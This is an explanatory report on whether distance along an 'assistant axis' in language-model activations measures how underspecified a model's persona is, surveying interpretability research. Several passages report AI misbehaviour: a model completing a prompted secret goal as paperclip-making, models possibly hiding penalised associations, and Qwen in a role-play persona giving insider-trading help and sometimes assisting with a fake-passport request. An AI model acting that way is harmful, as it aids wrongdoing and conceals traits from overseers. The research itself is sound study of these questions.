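# Does distance from an assistant direction measure how underspecified a language model's persona is?

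## What are an assistant direction and an underspecified persona?

A chat assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a large language model that plays one character, a helpful AI, almost all of the time. The same model can play a pirate or a tax lawyer if a user asks. Researchers have found that the model's internal state differs between the two cases in a fairly regular way. An assistant direction is a direction in that state that separates the default character from role-play, and any response can be placed along it. Other writers argue that the default character is itself underspecified, because training fixed its duties and left much else open. The report's question is whether a response's position along the assistant direction also shows how much training has left open about the character.

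### Characters and coordinates

A language model begins as a base model, which its developer trains to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. Nothing in that task favours one speaker over another. *The many masks LLMs wear*, an introduction to the subject from the newsletter Understanding AI, says that a base model "has no default personality" and mimics whoever wrote the text in front of it. Doing that well takes some modelling of people. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from the AI company Anthropic, discusses a short story that a base model helped to write. In the story, Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to keep track of what each of them wants. A persona is a character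 of this kind whose words and choices a language model is producing.

Post-training turns the base model into a chat assistant. Developers have it imitate curated conversations, reward it for replies that people prefer, and sometimes train it to follow a written specification of good conduct. The assistant persona is the helpful AI character that the model then plays by default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) conclude from experiments on three models that post-training moves a model toward one region of the space of characters it can play but "only loosely tethers" it there.

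As a language model processes text, each successive layer computes a new, long list of numbers for every token. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. We can treat the numbers as coordinates, so each activation is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction is an arrow in that space.

An activation's projection onto a direction is its position along a line in that direction, measured where a perpendicular from the activation meets the line. The projection ignores how far the activation is from the line, so two activations that are far apart can have the same projection. Multiplying each coordinate of the activation by the matching coordinate of a direction of length one, then adding the products, gives the projection. For example, the points (3, 4) and (5, 2.5) both project to 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8).

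An assistant direction is any direction meant to put a model's default behaviour toward one end and other personas toward the other. The main example is Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis, which is the model's average activation when it answers as itself minus its average activation when it plays other characters. A response's assistant distance is how far it lies from the default assistant's position along such a direction.

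### The thinly drawn assistant

The argument that the assistant persona is underspecified at its core comes from *the void*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2025). A base model writing as a lawyer can draw on text about a great many lawyers. The assistant, nostalgebraist argues, began as a character with almost no prior text behind it, and models filled it in later from what people wrote about AI. Yazan (2026) makes the same point in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, writing that the assistant has "a job description but no biography". Its makers said that it should be helpful, honest and harmless, but did not give it a memory across conversations or a settled account of what it is.

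According to Marks and colleagues, Askell and colleagues made a rudimentary assistant in 2021 by putting fourteen sample conversations in a base model's prompt and having the model write the assistant's next line. The model had to infer whatever those conversations did not cover.

Some of the guesses may come from fiction about AI. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants, and began its private reasoning for it with half a sentence about not revealing a secret goal. The model completed the sentence with making paperclips, the stock example in stories of AI takeover. They find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal, and think it more likely that the model borrowed it from fictional AIs. Because the half-sentence called for a secret goal, the result is poor evidence that the assistant has one, but better evidence of what the model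 draws on when it has to fill in a missing detail.

Marks and colleagues offer a more formal account of the same process, with a more crowded starting point. Under their persona selection model, pre-training (the base model's training) leaves the model with a whole spread of possible characters, and post-training picks out and refines one of them. Each training example, a prompt *x* with an approved reply *y*, counts as evidence about who the assistant is. Characters likely to have given that reply gain weight and the others lose it. In symbols, the weight of a character *h* after training is proportional to

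w₀(h) × P(y₁ | x₁, h) × P(y₂ | x₂, h) × …

where w₀(h) is the weight that *h* had before post-training. Now take two characters who would have answered every training example alike. Each factor is the same for both, so the odds between them stay where pre-training left them, however long the training runs. They may still differ on a question that no example touched, and there the model has no trained answer. Marks and colleagues accept the consequence: what comes out of post-training is still a distribution over assistants, and chance and context help to decide which version turns up in a given conversation.

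Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, objected in the discussion of nostalgebraist's essay that this overstates the influence of pre-training. He was responding to the worry that writing about misaligned AI could help to bring it about. If there were only two personas, a good one and a bad one, he wrote, more talk of misalignment in the training text might shift the balance between them by a couple of bits, but post-training applies orders of magnitude more pressure. janus, another pseudonymous writer on language models, agreed that no particular content in the training text is likely to do harm in isolation, but replied that the traces of earlier chatbots in that text influence later models deeply, and that post-training can transform this influence much more easily than erase it. For example, if developers penalise every mention of Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's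 Bing chatbot, a model may learn to hide the association while keeping it.

By this formula, Hubinger is right when training examples distinguish the two personas, because each such example multiplies the odds. If no example distinguishes them, the extra pressure leaves the odds unchanged. Vivek Hebbar pointed out in the same thread that real training may follow Bayes' rule only loosely, so the formula is a rough guide. One experimental result also counts against complete swamping. Tice and colleagues, whose 2026 work Marks and colleagues cite, found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AI to pre-training data made the assistant behave worse even after post-training, while descriptions of well-behaved AI made it behave better.

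In the same discussion, Chris Leong observed that the void has shrunk because developers now put much more effort into specifying their models' character in detail. Richard Ngo doubted that the void is peculiar to AI. He argued that being "Richard" does not specify what Richard should think of an essay, and that people also work out their opinions from a thin story about who they are. If both are right, every character is underspecified to some degree, and that degree varies between models, so it makes sense to measure it.

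### A definition that someone could measure

A persona is underspecified to the extent that training leaves its behaviour undetermined, so that incidental features of the prompt, the context or the training run decide it. Researchers can measure this by asking the persona a question many times and changing only things that should not matter, such as the wording of the question or an unrelated exchange before it. They can also resample the answer, since a model normally picks each token partly at random. The best test is to repeat the post-training with a different random seed and ask the new model the same question. The more the answer varies, the less training determined it.

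Whether a persona is underspecified depends on which changes in context "should not matter". *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona by traits and values that persist, and allows behaviour to vary. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends is still one person, because persona and situation together predict what that person does. A model may therefore be well specified even if it gives a child and a surgeon different answers about anaesthetics, but not if it gives the same surgeon different answers after a change of punctuation.

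A simple score is the chance that two answers drawn under independently chosen conditions disagree. If the possible answers occur with frequencies p₁, p₂ and so on, the score is 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …). It is 0 when the answer never changes and 0.5 when two answers each occur half the time.

The assistant's name is very well settled. *Many Are My Names* (2026) prints a sample in which Google's Gemma introduces itself as Gemma, a large language model made at Google DeepMind. When the researchers artificially strengthened an internal feature associated with narrative, the model began to say that it had no name in the way humans do, but it still gave the name "Gemma". Under a role-play prompt, the same model becomes an archivist called Lyra Silversong. That change doesn't show that the assistant's name is unsettled, because the prompt asked for a different character.

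An example of an unsettled question is which of two qualities a future update should improve in the assistant, such as fairness or clarity about its own preferences. Yazan asked four models questions of this form, using 32 qualities adapted from psychological questionnaires and presenting every pair in both orders. For two of the models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, nearly half of the decisive choices flipped when the order was reversed. When a choice flips, the order has determined the answer, and the disagreement score across the two orders is 0.5, the maximum for two options.

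The broad ranking was much steadier. Honesty won 84% of its match-ups on average and pride won under 10%, and only 26 of 384 comparisons between framings of the task showed a reliable shift. So a persona can be specified in general but not in detail, and a single score for the whole persona will depend on which questions went into it. The flips could also reflect stable indifference, because Yazan's task forced the model to choose even if it had no preference between two qualities. A test that allowed "no preference" as an answer would distinguish stable indifference from an unsettled preference.

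Characters other than the assistant vary in the same way. In *PICon* (2026), researchers asked several persona agents (models set up to play an assigned character) basic get-to-know-you questions, wiped the conversation, and asked again. On average, agents from a system called DeepPersona scored 0.92 for consistency between sessions, those from the commercial service Character.ai scored 0.55, and those from Consistent LLM scored 0.31. When the researchers then removed the randomness from sampling and shuffled the order of the questions, Consistent LLM's score fell to 0.15, so random sampling cannot fully explain its inconsistency.

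Any score of this kind has two limits. First, a consistent answer may not be one the developers chose, so an assistant that named paperclips every time would count as fully specified. Second, tests on one finished model cannot detect which answers depended on chance in the training run. If two runs differ only in their random seed, and one produces a model that always answers A while the other produces a model that always answers B, each model looks settled when tested alone. Detecting the difference requires running post-training twice and comparing the results.

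### The proposal, and what would make it valid

The proposal under test is that a persona is less well specified the further it lies from the assistant end of an assistant direction. Post-training focuses mostly on one character, so a model that has moved away from that character has also moved away from most of the examples that could have settled its behaviour. The link to underspecification is an inference. Lu and colleagues built their axis to track how far a model has moved from its default persona, and they checked it against role-play and harmful behaviour, not underspecification. The proposal also infers how widely a persona's behaviour varies from the persona's position, but a projection measures only the position.

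A projection still has considerable practical appeal. It needs only one multiplication and one addition per coordinate, on numbers the model has already computed to reply, whereas Yazan needed 7,936 responses from each model to map one small part of its character. It also yields a continuous value at every token, so an observer can follow it through a conversation. Nobody has to grade the reply to take a reading, although Lu and colleagues did use a second language model as a judge when they sorted the role-play responses that went into the axis. The main practical restriction is that the observer must be able to see the activations, which companies that sell a model only through an interface do not usually expose.

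A metric is valid if it tracks what it is meant to measure, and reliable if it gives the same reading when that thing has not changed. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kilograms every morning for a person of constant weight is reliable, but it is not a valid measure of that person's fitness, and improving the scale would not make it one. The assistant distance is reliable in one sense, since running the same text through the same model gives essentially the same projection. A harder test of reliability is whether it gives similar results with different role-play characters or at a different layer. Even passing both tests would not show that the distance measures how underspecified a persona is, which the proposal depends on.

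Checking the metric requires a criterion, which here means behaviour measured independently of the metric. The disagreement score is a natural candidate. *PICon*'s re-asking procedure resembles the test–retest check that psychologists run on a questionnaire, but psychologists suspect the questionnaire when the same person answers differently a week later. With a persona, the difference between sessions is what researchers want to measure, provided that they have asked often enough to estimate it well.

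Measurement error weakens the observed correlation between two measures. In classical test theory, if the errors in the two measures are independent, the observed correlation equals the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Suppose the assistant distance has a reliability of 0.9 and a disagreement score based on a handful of samples has a reliability of 0.5. Even if the true correlation were 1, the observed correlation would be about 0.67.

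Correlated errors can push the figure the other way. Lu and colleagues found that pushing a model far from the assistant end often makes it speak in a mystical, theatrical style. Ornate prose varies more between samples than plain prose does, and a careless grader could count two flowery versions of the same answer as a disagreement. Distance would then appear to predict underspecification when it only predicted style.

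## How is distance from the assistant direction computed?

Researchers first compute the assistant direction once for each model, from several hundred thousand sample responses. They can then measure where any new response falls along it. Lu and colleagues did this for three chat models whose weights anyone can download: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which have 27, 32 and 70 billion parameters.

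### Getting a model into character

Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to help list 275 roles, from gamer and editor to oracle and hive. Claude also wrote five system prompts for each role, which are instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Each prompt told the model to be the character in a slightly different way. One prompt for a programmer might stress an encyclopedic knowledge of programming languages, and another a love of debugging.

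The model then answered 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 responses per role and 330,000 per model. The questions were the same for every role, so they can't account for differences between the roles' average activations. They were meant to draw different answers from different characters. One, for example, was about how the model views people who take credit for others' work.

The default assistant also answered the questions on the list, once with no system prompt and once under each of four neutral prompts, such as "Respond as yourself". This produced another 1,200 responses.

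Telling a model to be a ghost doesn't guarantee that it will answer as one. A second language model, GPT-4.1-mini, therefore judged every role-play response on a scale from 0 to 3:

- 0 if the model refused to answer
- 1 if it said that it could not be the character but could help with related tasks
- 2 if it still identified itself as an AI but showed some of the character's attributes
- 3 if it played the character fully, for example by not mentioning that it was an AI

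Lu and colleagues discarded responses scored 0 or 1 and averaged the 2s ("somewhat role-playing") and 3s ("fully role-playing") separately. They included an average only if the role had at least ten responses in that category, so a role could contribute two averages, such as "somewhat robot" and "fully robot", one or none. This left 448 of a possible 550 averages for Gemma, 463 for Qwen and 377 for Llama. The Assistant Axis uses only the fully role-playing averages.

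The filter keeps refusals and replies in the assistant's own voice out of the role-play average, which they would pull toward the default. It also affects the resulting direction, because the top grade depends partly on whether a response mentions being an AI. The direction must therefore partly separate text that mentions this from text that doesn't. At least one of the neutral prompts adds to this effect by telling the model that it is a large language model.

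The filter may also change which characters the assistant is compared with. In a separate test with questions such as "Who are you?", Lu and colleagues found that models usually took on roles like lawyer and debugger while still calling themselves an AI. If the models did the same on the 240 questions, those roles received fewer 3s, and some may have dropped out. The average character at the far end of the axis would then be more like a bard or a ghost than the average of the original 275 characters.

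The share of responses that pass also varies by language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the procedure in 31 languages with Qwen 3 32B, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. In languages with a large share of the web's text, 82% of responses earned the top grade, compared with 38% in languages with a very small share. When they reran the analysis with every response included, the main differences they had found between languages remained, so the filter didn't create those differences.

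### From responses to an axis

Each layer of these models adds its output to a running total, a vector called the residual stream. Lu and colleagues recorded this vector for every token of a response and averaged over the tokens. They then averaged over all the responses that passed the filter for a given role, which produced a mean activation for that role, called a role vector. They computed role vectors at every layer, but most of their analyses used the middle layer, which is layer 32 of 64 in Qwen.

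The axis is then a single subtraction:

Assistant Axis = (mean default activation) − (mean of the fully role-playing role vectors)

The second term averages role vectors rather than individual responses, so a character with ten surviving responses counts as much as one with 1,200. The default end of the axis is one character that the model plays all the time, while the other end is an average over a few hundred characters and may not be close to any individual response.

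Averaging over tokens hides any change of character within a reply. Projecting the average gives the same value as averaging the tokens' projections, so a reply that starts as a pirate and ends as a helpful AI can get the same score as one that plays the pirate half-heartedly throughout. Telling the two apart requires looking at the tokens separately.

### Where the default assistant sits

Subtracting one group's mean activation from another's always gives a direction, even if the activations are random, so the direction's existence doesn't show that the model organises characters around it. To test whether it does, Lu and colleagues analysed the role vectors without using the default.

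They used principal component analysis on each model's 377 to 463 role vectors, including the "somewhat" ones. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. It took 4 components to account for 70% of the variance for Gemma, 8 for Qwen and 19 for Llama. These are small numbers for a space with thousands of dimensions, so characters differ from one another in a fairly limited number of ways.

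The first component looks similar in all three models. It runs from characters such as the bard, the ghost and the leviathan to roles such as the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant. The roles' positions along it have a correlation above 0.92 between any two models. Later components are less similar across models. In Qwen and Llama, the second runs roughly from collective beings, such as a swarm or a hive, to individuals, such as a teenager. In Gemma, it runs from informal roles to systematic ones.

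Lu and colleagues then placed the default assistant on each of the top ten components, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the most extreme role vectors. It was 0.03 from one end of the first component, but between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of the other nine, where 0.50 is the exact middle. The assistant is therefore extreme only on the first component. This is better evidence for an assistant direction than the subtraction is, because the method did not force the default to land near the end of the most important component.

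Distance measured along one direction can miss large changes in persona. Principal components are at right angles to each other, so a persona can move far along any of the other nine without moving along the first. Other characters lie on both sides of the assistant on each of those nine components, and a model could become one of them while its position on the first stayed the same.

The assistant axis and the first principal component are different vectors that point in similar directions (their cosine is above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model). The first component is so closely associated with the assistant that some writers treat the two as the same, as *Where is the Mind?* (2026) does. Lu and colleagues recommend computing the axis by subtraction because another model's first component may represent something else.

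All these positions depend on the list of roles. Lu and colleagues say that the list is probably incomplete and that prompting elicits characters imperfectly. A list made up mostly of similar professions, with few supernatural characters, would have different main components, and the default might no longer be at the edge of the first component.

The components of persona space together explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations, depending on the model, across 18,777 assistant responses from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the response.

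Much of this structure seems to predate post-training. Gemma 2 27B is also available as a base model, so Lu and colleagues ran the chat model's role-play responses through the base model and repeated the analysis. The first three components had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the chat model (1 would mean an identical direction), and the default responses again fell at one end of the first component. Because the base model was reading text written by the chat model, the test shows that the two represent the same text in nearly the same way, but not that the base model would play the assistant when generating its own text. Anthropic suggests in its summary of the research that the assistant may have inherited properties from human archetypes such as therapists and consultants.

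A model can already distinguish a consultant's prose from a ghost's before post-training has shaped either persona, so a persona's position on the axis does not simply reflect how much post-training it has received.

### Four ways to read a position

There are several ways to measure where a response lies relative to the direction. Let *h* be the response's average activation, *d* the default mean and *r* the role mean, all at the same layer. The axis is *v* = *d* − *r*, and *u* = *v*/|*v*| is the axis divided by its length, so that *u* has length one. A dot between two vectors means multiplying their matching entries and adding the results.

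- Raw projection: *h* · *u*. This is how far along the direction the response lies, in the units of the activations.
- Cosine: (*h* · *u*) / |*h*|. This depends only on the angle between the response's activation and the axis. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
- Rescaled position: *t* = (*h* − *r*) · *v* / |*v*|². This is 0 at the role mean and 1 at the default mean.
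- Perpendicular distance: |*h* − *r* − *tv*|. This is how far the response lies from the line through the two means.

When researchers call a response far from the assistant, they usually mean that its raw projection is low. The assistant distance is the default's projection minus the response's, which equals |*v*| × (1 − *t*). It is negative when the response lies beyond the default mean. Within one model and one layer, the raw projection and the rescaled position put responses in the same order, so choosing between them doesn't affect a correlation.

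The length of the axis, which is the gap between the default and role means, matters when comparing distances across models, layers or languages. Yoo and colleagues measured it in Qwen as 23.17 for English and 28.25 for Chinese, so a response that moves 10 units toward the role-play end crosses 43% of the gap in English but 35% in Chinese.

Published readings also follow different conventions. *Many Are My Names* uses a direction of length one for Gemma 3 4B but points it from the assistant toward the personas, so positive movement is away from the assistant. Sun and Zhang (2026), who study single traits in *Persona Vectors in Games*, multiply by the full vector without scaling it to length one, which multiplies every reading by the vector's length. In the map of roles from the original research, Lu and colleagues colour the roles by projection onto the axis, while Anthropic's version colours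 them by cosine.

An example in three dimensions shows how much the measures can disagree. The default mean is (4, 1, 0) and the role mean is (1, 1, 0), so the axis is (3, 0, 0), its length is 3, and *u* is (1, 0, 0). Response A is at (2, 3, 1) and response B is at (2, −5, 4).

| Point | Coordinates | Raw projection | Cosine | Rescaled position | Perpendicular distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
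| Default mean | (4, 1, 0) | 4 | 0.97 | 1 | 0 |
| Role mean | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Response A | (2, 3, 1) | 2 | 0.53 | 0.33 | 2.24 |
| Response B | (2, −5, 4) | 2 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 7.21 |

Both responses have an assistant distance of 2 and a rescaled position of 0.33, a third of the way from the role mean to the default mean. These values match because the projection keeps only the first coordinate, even though the responses are 8.5 units apart, nearly three times the gap between the two means.

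The cosine does separate A from B, but it also puts the role mean (0.71) closer to the assistant than response A (0.53), although A lies further toward the default along the axis. This happens because the cosine divides by the length of the whole activation, so a response with larger components in other directions scores lower even if its position along the axis is the same.

Reporting the perpendicular distance alongside the projection would not isolate differences in character, because most of the variance in ordinary chat lies outside persona space. Response B could be far from the line because it comes from an unusual character, or because it is about organic chemistry and full of formulas. One remedy would be to keep only the part of the activation that lies within the role components before measuring its distance from the line. That should remove much of the topic's effect, though it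 would also remove any aspect of character that the 275 roles did not capture.

All four formulas rely on the assumption that being the assistant corresponds to a straight line in activation space, which Lu and colleagues call "likely flawed". Models may represent some of the information nonlinearly. For example, the assistant might occupy a small region with other characters all around it, and then no single direction would lead from it to all of them. Lu and colleagues add that some aspects of the persona may be stored in the model's weights without showing up in its activations, and no projection could detect those.

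### Directions for single traits

The Assistant Axis adapts a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 for finding persona vectors, which are directions for one character trait, such as sycophancy. The method starts from a plain-language description of the trait. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, the extraction needs no other input.

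Sun and Zhang give a clear worked case, for altruism in the small model Qwen 2.5-7B. They described altruistic responses as ones that emphasise benefiting others, often at a cost to the speaker, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charitable giving and helping coworkers. The model answered each dilemma under five prefixes that encouraged altruism and five that discouraged it, for 500 responses in all. GPT-4.1-mini rated every response from 0 to 100 for altruism. Sun and Zhang kept a pair only if the response meant to be altruistic scored at least 50 and its counterpart scored below 50. They averaged each response's activations over its tokens, subtracted the unaltruistic member of each pair from the altruistic one, and averaged the differences:

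persona vector = average over the kept pairs of (activation with the trait − activation without it)

The altruism vector comes from layer 20 of 28, where its effects were stable and interpretable. Projecting a new response onto it gives a score for altruism, just as projecting onto the Assistant Axis gives a score for how assistant-like the response is.

This contrast is cleaner than the one used to compute the axis, because the model receives instructions for both sides and only the trait is supposed to differ. But the two ends may not be opposites. Sun and Zhang found that prefixes encouraging self-interest gave projections similar to those with no prefix. They suggest that the model may be self-interested by default, or that altruism and selfishness don't lie on one line. If a trait as simple as altruism has no clear opposite, "not the assistant" is unlikely to be a single thing.

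The method also requires the model to produce text that shows the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied it to 53 traits in two models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused to produce any positive examples when the word "evil" appeared in the system prompt, so no vector could be computed. Zeng and colleagues still recovered a working direction by extracting it from a fine-tuned variant of the model and transferring it back, so the first extraction failed because of the refusals and not because the model lacked the direction. The Assistant Axis has a milder version of this problem, since any character that a model doesn't fully play drops out of the role mean unnoticed.

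Lu and colleagues also ran the trait method on 240 traits, and the main component again had an assistant-like end, running from conscientious, methodical and calm at that end to flippant, mercurial and bitter at the other. In Qwen, the traits whose vectors point most closely toward the assistant end of the axis itself include transparent, grounded and flexible, and those that point away from it include enigmatic, subversive and dramatic. Several of these traits describe a manner of speaking as much as they describe values.

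Trait vectors also give more detail than distance alone. A response has a projection onto each of the 240 vectors, so two personas at the same distance from the assistant could still have visibly different trait profiles. The default assistants differ in their traits too. The traits closest to Gemma's default include calm and methodical, Qwen's include educational and meticulous, and Llama's include diplomatic and supportive. A persona at the assistant end is therefore close to that model's own assistant, whose character differs somewhat from one model to another.

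### Which models the recipe covers

None of the three models was a frontier model when Lu and colleagues studied them, and none reasoned at length before answering (Qwen 3 can, but they switched that mode off). All three are also dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, whereas many newer models are mixtures of experts, which use only some. Lu and colleagues list all of these as limits.

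Reasoning models write out private reasoning before their reply, so researchers must decide whether to include those tokens when averaging over the response. The original method didn't require this choice. The reasoning and the reply can differ in character. When Zeng and colleagues steered gpt-oss-20b with the transferred "evil" vector, the refusals that remained appeared inside its reasoning. Averaging over both parts together would blur that difference.

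The trait method carries over to reasoning models in some form. *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) extracts vectors for eight reasoning personas, including an "explorer", in three reasoning models. The vectors overlap so much that they occupy the equivalent of about two to four independent directions. This resembles the compact persona space of the older models, but these vectors separate reasoning styles from each other, while an assistant direction has to separate the default character from all the others.

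## Can a position on a line show how undetermined a persona is?

The assistant distance is an average position on a line. How undetermined a persona is depends on how much its behaviour varies when nothing important has changed. No formula converts one into the other, so the proposal can work only if the two are correlated in real models.

### Position, spread and susceptibility

It helps to keep three quantities apart:

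- Position is where the average response lies. The assistant distance measures this.
- Spread is how much the responses differ from one another when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly.
- Susceptibility is how far a small, irrelevant change in the prompt or context moves the average response.

Underspecification concerns spread and susceptibility. A short calculation shows why position has no part in it. Give each response a score *y* for some behaviour, and suppose that

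*y* = *a* + *b* × *c* + *e*

where *a* is the average score, *c* is the size of an incidental change in the context (zero on average), *b* is the persona's susceptibility to such changes, and *e* is the random variation from sampling. If *c* and *e* are independent, the variance of the scores is

Var(*y*) = *b*² × Var(*c*) + Var(*e*)

The average *a* does not appear in the result. Adding 10 to every response's score would change the position by 10 and leave the variance unchanged.

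The invented numbers below describe two models that answer the same question, whether a nurse should report a colleague who took home a box of gloves. Each number is a position, rescaled so that 0 is the role mean and 1 is the default assistant's mean.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Readings from five responses | 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 | 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.95, 1.05 |
| Mean reading | 0.80 | 0.80 |
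| Standard deviation of the readings | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Mean reading after an unrelated remark about the weather | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Share of 100 answers that favour reporting | 100% | 50% |
| Disagreement score | 0 | 0.5 |

The two models have the same assistant distance, but A gives the same answer each time, while B is equally likely to give either answer. Recording the standard deviation of the readings would distinguish A from B, but this method would not always work. Calm, methodical prose can argue for or against reporting the colleague, so a third model could have A's readings and B's answers.

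*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* computes both the mean of a response's projection onto each of the paper's reasoning personas and the projection's volatility, which is its standard deviation over the response. Features like these did not clearly outperform projections onto random directions at predicting whether the model's answer was correct. Variation along a persona direction may therefore reflect general activity in the model as much as anything about the persona.

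Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, measured position, spread and susceptibility using embeddings of the models' text (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) rather than activations. They had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with a different model. A model's position was the centre of its final replies when it debated itself, and its spread was the average squared distance of those replies from the centre. Its susceptibility was how far a different partner pulled its final reply toward the partner's usual endpoint. GPT-4.1 nano moved easily, while Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly stayed in place and pulled other models toward it.

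Position and spread are easy to mix up, and one of Ko and Geiping's scores combines them. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the first model's spread, and they treat values above 1 as evidence that the models settle in separate regions. But the average squared distance between two groups of points equals the squared distance between their centres plus the spread of each group. The score is therefore above 1 even if the centres coincide, and would be 2 if the groups also had the same spread. Four of the eight models they list scored below 2. Their repeated runs, in which a model returned to a similar region with different random seeds, are better evidence for separate regions.

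### Near or far, determined or undetermined

Distance and determinacy can combine in four ways:

| | Behaviour determined | Behaviour undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Near the assistant end | The default assistant giving its name | The default assistant facing a dilemma that its training never touched |
| Far from the assistant end | A sharply drawn pirate | A "wraith" that the prompt does not describe further |

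The proposal fits the top-left and bottom-right cases, but the other two are counterexamples. A pirate persona is far from the assistant, yet it is well specified because adventure stories supply its voice, trade and opinions. A default assistant can be exactly at the default mean and still have no settled answer. For example, when Yazan reordered two options, nearly half of the decisive choices in two models flipped.

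Some evidence suggests that assigned characters can be more consistent than the default. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a 12-item questionnaire on symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), scored from 0 to 36. The models answered either as themselves or as a person with low, moderate or high symptoms, with 50 independent runs for each combination of model, persona and prompt wording. Each model also wrote a first-person account of a workday. Three of the seven (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro) then rated every account, including their own, for the same symptoms without seeing the persona instructions.

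| Persona | Mean self-report | Standard deviation, self-report | Standard deviation, observer rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 14.70 | 4.45 | 1.75 |
| Low symptoms | 1.22 | 1.51 | 1.88 |
| Moderate symptoms | 18.50 | 3.99 | 3.82 |
| High symptoms | 29.00 | 2.59 | 2.71 |

The default's self-report answers varied more than those of any assigned persona. This makes sense because being an assistant doesn't determine the answer to a question like how often you lose your keys, while the prompt for the high-symptom persona almost does.

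Several things weaken this result. The low-symptom persona's average is close to the bottom of the scale, which leaves little room for variation. The standard deviations also pool seven models, so some of the default's spread comes from differences between models rather than inconsistency within one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's default had a standard deviation of 0.88, slightly below its low-symptom persona (1.06) and its high-symptom persona (1.21). In the observer ratings, the default was the most consistent of the four. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also did not record activations, so we can only presume that the assigned personas were further from the assistant end. Still, the self-reports show that giving a model a character to play can narrow its answers.

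A conversation in the original research on the axis reverses the expected order more directly. Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B to be an information broker who facilitates insider trading. Its readings fell, and it consistently gave unethical information. The user then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research, and the readings climbed back into the assistant's range. At that point, Qwen refused a request about obtaining a fake passport in half of the reruns. It was less consistent about helping with wrongdoing near the assistant end than far from it, but an observer who relied on the readings alone would have concluded that its behaviour had become more settled. This is only one conversation, the harmful questions differed, and the broker instruction was still in the context when Qwen's answers varied.

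Distance also doesn't show which character the model has moved toward. Lu and colleagues found that angel and demon personas are at similar distances from the assistant, though the model gives harmful answers more often as the demon.

### The best case for the proposal

Distance from the assistant end of the line could still be a useful guide to how underspecified a persona is, if post-training determines behaviour only near that end. The two could be correlated in the way that house prices often fall with distance from a city centre, even though distance doesn't measure price.

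The reason to expect this is the same as the reason for the proposal. Few post-training examples apply to a model that has moved far from the assistant, so it has to rely on pre-training and the prompt.

This version of the proposal makes predictions that researchers could check:

- Within one model, the disagreement score should rise with distance when the questions are the same and the prompts describe each character in equal detail.
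- The rise should be steeper in the chat model than in its base model. Gemma's base model represents characters along nearly the same directions, so if disagreement rises just as steeply there, post-training is not the reason.
- Two models that differ only in the random seed of their post-training should agree near the assistant end and diverge further out.
- Pirates and other well-documented characters should be more consistent than their distance suggests, and accounting for how much text exists about a character should improve the prediction.

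The broker conversation suggests that disagreement might instead peak at intermediate distances, if a model's persona is least settled partway between two well-defined characters. A simple correlation could then be near zero even though distance and disagreement were closely related, so researchers should plot disagreement across the full range of distances.

The prediction about random seeds is the most informative, because a model can be perfectly consistent about something nobody specified. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, showed this with three coding models. One task asked for a function that returns the maximum value in a list containing whole numbers, decimals and text, but did not say whether decimals count. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assumed every time that they do, while the task's hidden tests accepted only whole numbers. In MBPP, a set of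 short Python problems, the models settled on a single wrong interpretation in over 10% of the original tasks. With deliberately ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions, the rate rose above 50% in some cases.

Here the prompt was underspecified rather than the persona, but the consistent answers of a persona far from the assistant direction could also be an accident of one training run.

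### What the drift experiments measured

Lu and colleagues tracked positions through whole conversations, though they did not test these predictions. They used three frontier models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) to simulate users, so that the quirks of any one simulator would matter less. The conversations covered coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI. For each of these four domains, the researchers wrote five user profiles, such as a graduate student who turns to a chatbot late at night when no therapist is available. Kimi K2 then generated 20 topics for each profile, which gave 100 conversations per domain, each up to 15 turns long. The model under study had no system prompt, so it started every conversation as the default assistant.

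In coding and writing conversations, the readings mostly stayed within the assistant's range. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they fell toward the role-play end in all three models and with all three simulated users. Gemma also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because the users asked for particular creative voices. Llama drifted most in philosophical conversations and least in writing ones.

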